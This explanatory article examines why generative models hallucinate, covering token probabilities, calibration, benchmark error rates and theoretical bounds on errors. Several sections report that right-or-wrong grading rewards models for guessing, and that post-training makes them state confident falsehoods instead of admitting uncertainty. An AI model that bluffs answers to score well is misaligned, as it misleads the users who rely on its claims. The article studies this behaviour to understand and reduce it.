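# Causes of hallucination in generative models: unfamiliar inputs, adversarial inputs and decoding

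## How generative models produce answers, and what counts as a hallucination

A generative model is a program that has learned from a large number of examples to produce new text, images or sound resembling them. Large language models write text. Vision-language models also take images as input and write text about them. Both sometimes give a fluent, confident answer that is false or that the given document or image does not support. Researchers call this a hallucination. Proposed explanations include inputs unlike anything in the training data, inputs designed to mislead the model, and errors in decoding, the last step, which turns the model's computation into text. Distinguishing these explanations requires some knowledge of how the model computes its output.

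### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that may be a whole word or part of one. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare surname may take four or five. The model's vocabulary of tokens is fixed in advance and often holds 100,000 or more. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors inside the model are called its activations. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer.

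Attention moves information between positions in the text. At each position, a layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the current vector. It takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own, scales the results, turns them into weights that sum to one, and adds up the value vectors in proportion to those weights. In "The capital of Australia is", the vector at "is" can take in much of the value vector from "Australia". A layer runs many such operations in parallel, then applies a small network to each position separately. After dozens of layers, the vector at the last position depends on the whole text so far.

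From that last vector the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that only three tokens can follow "The capital of Australia is", and that their logits are 2 for "Canberra", 1 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Melbourne". Softmax turns these logits into the next-token distribution, with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. No token ever gets a probability of exactly zero, so false continuations always remain possible. The probabilities also sum to one for every input, even a question that has no answer. The network has no separate output for ignorance. Abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer or writes that it does not know, is a string of tokens that competes for probability with all the others.

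Decoding is the procedure that picks tokens from these distributions. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one; most chat services draw at random instead, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened the distribution. The chosen token joins the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to an input $x$ is therefore a product:

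$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The formula conditions each token on all the earlier ones, including wrong ones, so a model that has written "Sydney" goes on to compute what plausibly follows "Sydney". It also gives long answers low probabilities even if every token is nearly certain. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.99 each have a joint probability of about 0.37. Models that "reason" before answering generate tokens in the same way, but they write a long stretch of working before the final reply.

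### Training, images and internal features

Training sets the network's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers in its matrices. In pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to each next token of a huge corpus, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

When the next word in the corpus is "Canberra", a model that gave that word a probability of 0.67 has a loss of about 0.4, and a model that gave it 0.09 has a loss of about 2.4. The average loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the distribution the corpus was drawn from. Training therefore favors true statements only to the extent that people wrote true things. Under some assumptions, it is possible to prove a lower bound on the errors of a model that fits its corpus well.

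Training corpora are too large to check by hand. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives a range of 2 to 15 trillion tokens for small open models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and estimates that all of Wikipedia contains about 6 billion. Wikipedia, which names its sources, therefore makes up at most about 0.3% of any of these corpora if each article appears once. Most of the rest comes from the open web, which includes rumours and forum arguments.

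A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers post-train it on examples of good replies, and then on rewards from human raters, other models or automatic checks. The rewards change the objective from matching text to scoring well with a grader. If the grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that most benchmarks score answers this way and that this reinforces overconfidence during post-training.

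A vision-language model has to convert an image into vectors it can process alongside text. A common design cuts the image into small squares, so that an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16. An image encoder turns the patches into vectors, and a small network maps those into the space of the token vectors. The mapped vectors join the user's words in the input sequence, and attention draws on both. The output is still text from a softmax over tokens. Nothing in the design forces the answer to depend on the image. If the words of a question alone make "a fork" the likely answer, the model can output "a fork" whether or not the photograph contains one.

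Some researchers study hallucination by looking inside the network. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Because only a few directions can be active at once, many come to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular city or an error in code. Researchers call such a direction an internal feature.

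### What counts as a hallucination

According to Brunello, the term "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where researchers used it for output that was fluent in the target language but departed from the source sentence. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception-like experience without an external stimulus. The parallel is imperfect because a language model perceives nothing, and several rival terms exist. "Confabulation", the clinical word for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive, better describes the filling of gaps. Some philosophers prefer "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Another candidate is "mirage", which some use for the description of an image that nobody supplied. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also draws on confabulation, but only as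 an analogy. The choice of term has little bearing on the experiments, and "hallucination" is the established one.

Here, a hallucination means a plausible output that is false or that the given input does not support.

A factuality error is output that contradicts real-world facts. Suppose a student asks a model for research on memory in honeybees and gets a correctly formatted reference with two authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. The journal exists, but the article was never published. The student supplied no document that the answer could contradict, so the error is that the reference doesn't match the facts.

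A faithfulness error contradicts the input or goes beyond it. Suppose a news story reports that a trial found no difference between a drug and a placebo. A summary in which the drug reduced symptoms would contradict the story. If the summary adds that the trial took place in Denmark, and the story gives no location, the addition is unfaithful even if it is true. A faithfulness error is therefore not always a factual error, but the same error can be both. In an example of Brunello's, the input gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 feet), and the model's answer of 1,083 metres is false and contradicts the input.

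Researchers define hallucination differently. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, define it purely as output that neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents in its context support. They treat faulty reasoning, failures of a search tool, and stale or skewed training data as separate problems. The broader definition counts a falsehood repeated from training data as a hallucination, but theirs does not, because the output has a source. Lamba and colleagues, by contrast, include logical contradictions. The narrow definition is cleaner in theory but hard to apply, since outsiders rarely know what is in a training corpus. Fan and colleagues themselves use a proxy, asking the model for citations and checking those. For a study of causes, an advantage of the broader definition is that one can identify a hallucination from the output, the input and the facts, without first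 determining where it came from.

### Three meanings of "confident"

Descriptions of hallucinations nearly always include the word "confident", which can refer to three different measurements.

"Confidence" in a model's answer can mean three things. The softmax may have assigned the answer's tokens a high probability. The model may give the same answer when someone samples it ten or twenty times. Or the reply may be a flat statement, with no "probably" or "I think".

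These three measures often disagree. A model asked for the birthday of a minor nineteenth-century botanist may give a different date on each of ten runs, always in the same assured sentence. Its wording is confident, but by the other two measures it is close to guessing. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, each wording of the answer may have only a modest probability even if the answer never varies, because "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are different token sequences that divide the probability between them. Agreement between runs is informative only if the decoder samples at random, since greedy decoding returns the same output every time (apart from small numerical effects), even when the most probable token was barely ahead. Even with random sampling, a model can be consistently wrong if it puts most of its probability on "Sydney".

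For any of these measures one can ask whether it deserves trust. A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with the share of answers that are right: of all the answers to which it gives 80%, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The experimenter sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

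$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here is a made-up case with 100 answers.

| Average confidence in bin | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.105, so confidence is off by about ten points on average, and in this case the errors are all overconfidence. A low ECE does not mean few errors. The model in the table gets 69 answers right, and if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.69, its ECE would be zero, but a user couldn't tell which 31 to distrust. ECE also depends on how the experimenter sets the bins and measures confidence. For example, the same model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly overconfident in its wording.

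### What it takes to show a cause

Finding that hallucinations are more frequent on obscure topics does not show that obscurity causes them, because questions on those topics may also be longer or ask for more exact details. A stronger test is to change the input or the decoder, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the error goes away.

Suppose a doctor's notes mention a blood test that does not exist, and a model writes a paragraph interpreting the result. An experimenter can delete the mention, leave the rest of the notes alone, and run the same model with the same settings. If the paragraph disappears, the mention was a cause of it. But most decoders draw at random, so one run of each version proves little, and the experimenter has to compare rates over many runs or many inputs. Deleting the mention also changes other things, such as the length of the notes, so a good control is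 to replace the fake test with a real one whose name is about as long.

Interventions often reveal more than one cause. The fictitious blood test triggered the error, but only because the model already had a weakness, perhaps a tendency from training to accept whatever a prompt presupposes. Removing either would have prevented this particular error. Lamba and colleagues make a similar distinction in their scheme of root, trigger and manifestation. The distinction matters in practice because a filter that catches one trigger leaves the weakness in place for the next. It also means that an attack that reliably produces hallucinations does not by itself explain the errors that occur without an attack.

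A wrong answer can come from the model's probability distribution or from how the decoder chooses from it. In the Australian example, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.67 and "Sydney" 0.24, so a decoder that samples at random will write "Sydney" about one time in four. This is a selection error, a bad choice from a sound distribution, and greedy decoding removes it. If the probabilities were swapped, greedy decoding would write "Sydney" every time. That would be a model error, which random sampling would only hide occasionally. We can therefore tell the two apart by changing the decoder while keeping the model and the question fixed. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates were largely stable across temperature settings, which is evidence against random sampling as the main source of errors on their questions.

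The line between the two is less sharp than the example suggests. Putting a quarter of the probability on "Sydney" is arguably already a fault in the model. In a long answer, there may be no single token where the error began, and a wrong answer may be chosen over the right one only because the right one's probability is spread over more phrasings. A workable rule is to call the distribution "sound" when the right answer has the highest total probability across all its phrasings, though nobody can compute that total exactly for long answers.

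### Current error rates

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, measures recall by having models answer 3,000 short factual questions on 42 topics without search or other tools. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number graded incorrect, partial or not attempted.

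With that denominator, a model can have a low hallucination rate without being accurate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is next at 8%. A program that declined every question would score 0%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, but a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of all questions incorrectly. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

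The company's results for the preceding version of the model show the same tension, on the older question set. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% compared with 65.4%), but its hallucination rate was also higher (72.6% compared with 63.6%) because it attempted more questions. The net scores were level. Whether that is progress depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

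Models have improved since the benchmark first appeared. When the original version launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an 88% hallucination rate for the most accurate model at the time. Scores on v1.1 are not directly comparable with those on the original, because the company removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

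HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, tests models on tasks closer to research assistance. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims. For the first three subjects, the benchmark samples up to five claims from each reply. An automatic judge looks up the cited source, reading full texts and PDFs where it can, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. For coding, a whole reply fails if it contains an invented package, function or argument. The overall hallucination rate averages the four subjects, so it combines per-claim rates with a per-reply rate.

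Among models from around the start of 2026, the lowest hallucination rate was 30.2%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. The lowest without search was 53.8%, for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. On research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's references to missing or wrong sources from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, but in 29.5% of claims the model still attributed to a source something it did not contain. On coding, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with search than without. In a sample of about 120 claims, the judge's verdicts on content matched the human consensus 87.9% of the time, while the two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

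The two benchmarks' figures are therefore not directly comparable. AA-Omniscience divides wrong answers by all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined, whereas HalluHard divides unsupported claims by all claims. A model can lower its AA-Omniscience rate by declining to answer, while a reply with no claims mostly drops out of HalluHard's count. A true statement with a wrong citation counts as a hallucination on HalluHard but not on AA-Omniscience, which does not check citations. Both benchmarks use deliberately hard questions, so neither rate estimates how often a model misleads someone asking an everyday question. The choice of questions strongly affects the rate. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family without web access on LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, but GPT-5 without web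 access scores 71.8% on HalluHard.

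## Wrong answers to ordinary questions

Models also make mistakes on plain questions that aren't meant to mislead. These errors are the baseline for judging unfamiliar inputs, adversarial inputs and decoding, each of which explains only the errors it adds. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the most developed account of this baseline in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They prove that a model fitted closely to a corpus with no false statements will, under certain conditions, still produce falsehoods. They then argue that the usual way of grading models causes those falsehoods to persist.

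### Judging statements and generating them

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. It divides a finite set of plausible strings into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. The training distribution $p$ gives errors zero probability. The base model, which is the model after pretraining, has the distribution $\hat p$. Its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the probability that a string sampled from $\hat p$ belongs to $E$.

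Recognition is a yes-or-no task that Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test strings come from $p$ and are therefore valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a judge here: it accepts a string $x$ if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. The threshold is the probability each error would have if the model spread its whole output evenly over the errors. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of test strings that this judge gets wrong. Then for any base model

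$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration. If $A$ is the set of strings the judge accepts, then $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, the gap between the share of the model's output that falls in $A$ and the share of training text that does.

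The bound holds because both kinds of mistake by the judge imply errors by the model. When the judge accepts an error, the model gives that string a probability above $1/|E|$, but the string makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. The other kind of mistake is rejecting valid strings. If these make up 30% of the training text and $\delta$ is small, about 30% of the model's own output also consists of rejected strings. Valid strings can account for very little of that 30%, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and all of them together at most $|V|/|E|$, so the rest must be errors. Roughly, the model has learned how often people make statements of this sort without learning which ones are true.

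### Birthdays seen once, or never

Birthdays illustrate the bound, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that has learned the form of a birthday statement but no dates gives all 365 dates for a person the same probability. That probability is just below the threshold, so the judge rejects every statement. It is right about the false half of the test and wrong about the true half, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 0.5. If the corpus mentions everyone equally often and contains no abstentions, $\delta$ is zero, because the judge accepts nothing. The bound is then $1 - 1/364$, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, $364/365$, is almost identical. If the model had memorised every date, it would judge perfectly, and the bound would fall below zero and place no limit on its error rate.

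Real corpora lie between these extremes, so Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. The idea comes from an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If many people appear in a sample only once, many others who were about as likely to appear must have been missed, and the share of one-off examples estimates how often the next example will be about someone new. So if 20% of birthday statements are one-offs, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. The one-off facts are used to estimate how much is missing, and a model that memorises well could still recall those facts correctly.

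With $N$ training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$, and the 2 allows for two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues summarise the birthday case by saying that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact guarantee is a little weaker. With 100 million examples and $\delta = 0$ it comes to about 18%, and with one million it is under 8%. They also construct a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most about $\mathrm{sr}$, so for large corpora the bound could hardly be tighter.

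The theorem assumes that the questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Questions about any one obscure person are rare, but questions about obscure people are common, so a model can receive them daily without any shift in its inputs. Country capitals appear in a corpus many times, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound allows perfect accuracy, and models do rarely get capitals wrong.

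### How far the bound reaches

A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and this is consistent with the bound because of the $\delta$ term. If abstentions are rare in the corpus, nearly all of the program's output is a string that makes up almost none of the training text, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bound doesn't guarantee any errors. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached, which abstains on everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, though strictly the theorem covers only base models with a small $\delta$.

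Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If a model produced the strings in $A$ too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by a number slightly above one would reduce the training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the size of the slope of the loss under that rescaling, so it is zero wherever training has reached a minimum and the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. Post-training has a different objective and does not guarantee this. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, an older model, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude that aligned models should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated.

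This is compatible with the view of Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, that confident hallucination is a form of miscalibration and that developers should optimise for calibration. They mean that a model's confidence should reflect whether its answer is correct, whereas $\delta$ compares the model's output with its training text. A model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is well calibrated in both senses and is still wrong 364 times out of 365. The damage comes from stating one of those dates without any sign of doubt. A model that abstained instead would depart from the training text, so its $\delta$ would rise, but its confidence could still reflect how likely it was to be correct.

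The bound also assumes that the output is a random sample from $\hat p$. Greedy decoding wouldn't help when 365 dates are tied, since the decoder would still output one of them. But the choice of decoder can matter if the model can abstain. Suppose the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% and divides the other 90% evenly among the dates. Each date then has a probability of about 0.25%, so "I don't know" is the most probable complete answer, and a decoder that could find it would abstain every time. Greedy decoding picks one token at a time, so it might still begin with a digit.

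Facts that appear only once in the training data do not explain every error on an ordinary question. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, yet few titles are likely to appear only once, because authors list their publications on web pages, in CVs and in reference lists. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network represents such facts poorly and is less reliable than a plain database built from the same training data. Spelling is a clearer example, because the answer can be worked out from the prompt. Asked in 2025 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and found the one D.

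### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading discourages this because it always favours a guess over an abstention. A guess with a probability $q$ of being right earns $q$ points on average, so even a guess at an unknown birthday is worth 1/365 of a point.

A penalty for wrong answers changes that. Suppose a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of a guess is

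$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $q$ exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs three points, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of −1.8. An answer with an 80% chance still earns 0.2. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the threshold in the question itself, so that a model can adapt to it. When they looked at ten popular benchmarks, nine graded answers simply as right or wrong. The net score on AA-Omniscience corresponds to $t = 0.5$, a penalty of one point.

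In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested how the incentive affects a method for reducing hallucinations, using the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. Four models answered each question twice, and each model then judged whether its own two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer was kept; otherwise the model abstained. The table shows the results when the question did not mention how it would be scored. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

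| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who chose methods by accuracy alone would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score at every penalty tested. With no penalty, abstaining made no sense, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

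This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but weaker evidence that it caused the models' behavior, because nobody retrained them under another rule. One result suggests that incentives are only part of the problem. When the prompt announced a penalty of three or nine points, all four models, without the check, scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, so either their estimates of their chances were inaccurate or they failed to act on those estimates.

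*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to a causal test because it changes the training, teaching models to abstain according to a risk threshold. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, their hallucination rate fell rapidly as the threshold rose, while a Qwen3 model trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method adapted more slowly. So the tendency to guess depends at least partly on the training objective.

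### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion using a theorem from computability theory. They treat a language model as a computable function from questions to answers, and the truth as another function, $f$, that gives the one correct answer to each question. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is some question on which it differs from $f$.

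The proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. List the models as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$, counting each stage of training as a separate entry, and list all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ Define $f(s_0)$ as something other than $h_0$'s answer to $s_0$, $f(s_1)$ as something other than $h_1$'s answer to $s_1$, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question. The result is stronger if $f(s_i)$ differs from the answers of all the models from $h_0$ to $h_i$, because model $h_k$ is then wrong about every question from $s_k$ onwards, which is infinitely many. The list can consist of a single model, so the argument covers any computable model, whatever its architecture or training data.

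The theorem's weakness is that Xu and colleagues construct $f$, the correct answers, to contradict the models' own answers, and nothing suggests that birthdays or legal precedents behave like that. Their definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because it differs from the one correct answer. The theorem is therefore compatible with Kalai and colleagues' database, which abstains on questions outside its stock. Xu and colleagues' definition classes those abstentions as hallucinations, while Kalai and colleagues' does not. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, relies on this distinction when it calls hallucinations avoidable.

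Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. If question number $i$, counting from zero, comes up with probability $(1/2)^{i+1}$, then the questions from number 20 onwards together come up about once in a million times. They prove that, whatever the correct answers are and however the questions are distributed, some training procedure can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, given enough correct training data.

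The procedure Suzuki and colleagues use memorises every question and answer it has seen and returns an empty string for anything else. The amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the questions. With 27 characters there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ strings of length 20, so the procedure is not a practical way to build a model, and they do not present it as one. They also show that in the worst case no other method would need much less data. Their proof does establish that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people see in practice, so one has to look for the causes in the data or the algorithm. This agrees with the singleton bound, because the share of one-off facts and the guaranteed error rate both shrink as a corpus comes to cover nearly everything people ask. In the *Nature* version of 2026, Kalai and colleagues likewise describe hallucination as a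 product of training objectives and evaluation incentives, not an inherent defect.

### Errors on facts the model knows

If a model gives the right facts when asked for them directly, missing facts cannot explain its error. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for such errors with 2,925 questions about scientists. They paired scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles and had Gemini write a description that broadly fitted both, followed by a decisive fact that ruled one out. The model being tested saw the description and the two names and had to choose between them. Two probe questions, asked in separate prompts, tested whether it knew the decisive fact as it applied to each scientist. In a control condition, the prompt included both full profiles. No model had access to search.

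| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong when both probes were right | Wrong when a probe was missed | Wrong with profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 18.99% | 39.74% | 0.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 2.62% | 28.86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.23% | 34.46% | 41.30% | 3.38% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.56% | 6.04% | 27.89% | 0% |
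| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 2.01% | 19.05% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 2.59% | 27.27% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 7.91% | 34.52% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 6.25% | 37.20% | 0% |

Between 36% and 80% of each model's errors occurred on questions where it had answered both probes correctly, and at most 5.5% on questions where it had missed both. Supplying the profiles almost eliminated the errors, so the models could compare two scientists when given the facts. They often failed to use the right fact when the question did not ask for it by name. Longer reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 slightly and Gemini not at all.

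Not knowing a fact still mattered, since missing a probe raised Claude's error rate at high thinking from 2.62% to 28.86%, about elevenfold. A model can answer a probe correctly by luck, which would make some facts look better known than they are. Gemini's low rates deserve particular caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

These errors look different from guesses about a birthday. Hu and colleagues tried to detect a small Llama model's wrong answers from signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated samples. Their methods scored between 0.53 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model was often consistently wrong, so an agreement check like the one on SimpleQA would probably catch few of these errors.

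Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a Bayesian model of inference. A prompt activates a correct path, supported by the decisive fact, and a shortcut, meaning an association that was more frequent in pretraining. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{P(\text{shortcut})}{P(\text{correct})} \times \frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{shortcut})}{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{correct})}$$

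Their Assumption 3.1 and a companion assumption in effect set the last factor to one, which means that once the two candidates are active, the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between them. Since the shortcut is by definition the more frequent path, these assumptions build in most of the conclusion that it wins. The theorem describes what a model will do if it ignores the decisive fact, but does not explain why a model would ignore it. It also fits the data badly as a general description, because the models chose the right scientist on 63% to 97.5% of the questions.

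Hu and colleagues restrict the assumption to candidates that rarely appear together in the training data, where the model has had little chance to learn to distinguish them. They also offer a weaker version in which the prompt can shift the odds by a limited amount, so the model follows the shortcut only if the odds favored it strongly enough beforehand. That is more plausible, but testing it requires the pretraining frequencies, which they could not measure for commercial models. As the nearest substitute, they used each scientist's fame, based on the length, page views and external links of the scientist's Wikipedia page. Contrary to expectation, every model was wrong less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 at high thinking was wrong 8.20% of the time in those cases and 13.52% otherwise. Hu and colleagues infer that the shortcut is a specific link, such as that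 between a person and an award, and not a preference for famous names. This may be right, but their experiment did not test it.

Their second test required no recall, because everything needed for the answer was in the prompt or was common sense. Their motivating example is a person who lives 50 metres from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive there. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 everyday choices of this kind, Gemini made 3.6% errors, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. For 211 of the questions, at least one model gave a wrong answer. Under the narrower definition that Fan and colleagues use for HalluHard, these would be reasoning errors, not hallucinations. The questions were also designed to suggest an answer that a constraint rules out, so the rates are a poor guide to how often people run into such errors in ordinary use.

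### Tracing an error to fragments of the prompt

Testing directly for learned associations requires a model with a public training corpus. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) uses Olmo-7B, a small open model that has one. The paper studies subsequences, which are sets of tokens that occur in a given order but not necessarily side by side. In one example, a text describes a successful singer who was born in New York and never watched *The Lion King*, and breaks off after "He is El". The model continues with "ton John". Elton John wrote songs for the film but was not born in New York. Elvis Crespo was born there and would have fitted the description. Adding the sentence about the film made "Elton John" more likely, even though the singer it describes had not seen the film.

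Sun and colleagues measure the association between an input fragment $\tilde s$ and an output fragment $\tilde o$ as

$$\Psi(\tilde o, \tilde s) = \log \frac{P(\tilde o \text{ in output} \mid \tilde s \text{ in input})}{P(\tilde o \text{ in output})}$$

If "Elton John" appeared in 1% of all outputs and in 10% of those whose input mentioned the film, $\Psi$ would be $\log 10$, or about 2.3. If fragments act independently, their associations add up, and the model errs when the total for the false answer exceeds the total for the true one. A large gap produces a confident error like the Elton John one. If both totals are near zero, as for a fact that appears once or never in the corpus, the outcome depends largely on chance in decoding. The scheme can therefore account for the errors about both the scientists and the birthdays, but it is so general that almost any error would fit, and the independence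 assumption is unrealistic for natural language.

The tracing experiment, which intervenes on the input while holding the model fixed, is more informative than the scheme. For each hallucination, the algorithm created 512 variants of the prompt by swapping tokens for similar ones, and searched for the fragment most strongly associated with the false output. Sun and colleagues then kept that fragment, replaced the rest of the prompt in four ways, including with random tokens, and counted how often the same falsehood came back.

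With half of the tokens kept, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated the falsehood in 46.5% of cases on average, and Olmo-7B did so in 42.5%. With fragments of the same length chosen by the best competing method, the rates were 19.8% and 27.5%. The comparison matters more than the raw rates because some errors seem to recur almost whatever the prompt contains. On one set of numerical questions, every competing method tested on Llama also reproduced more than half of the errors. In another case, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a preprint from its link and instead described a famous 2014 paper on an optimisation method called Adam. Fragments of the link were enough to bring up the Adam paper again in the middle of random text. These are all older models, but the scientist questions show that newer ones still make errors that seem to come from strong associations.

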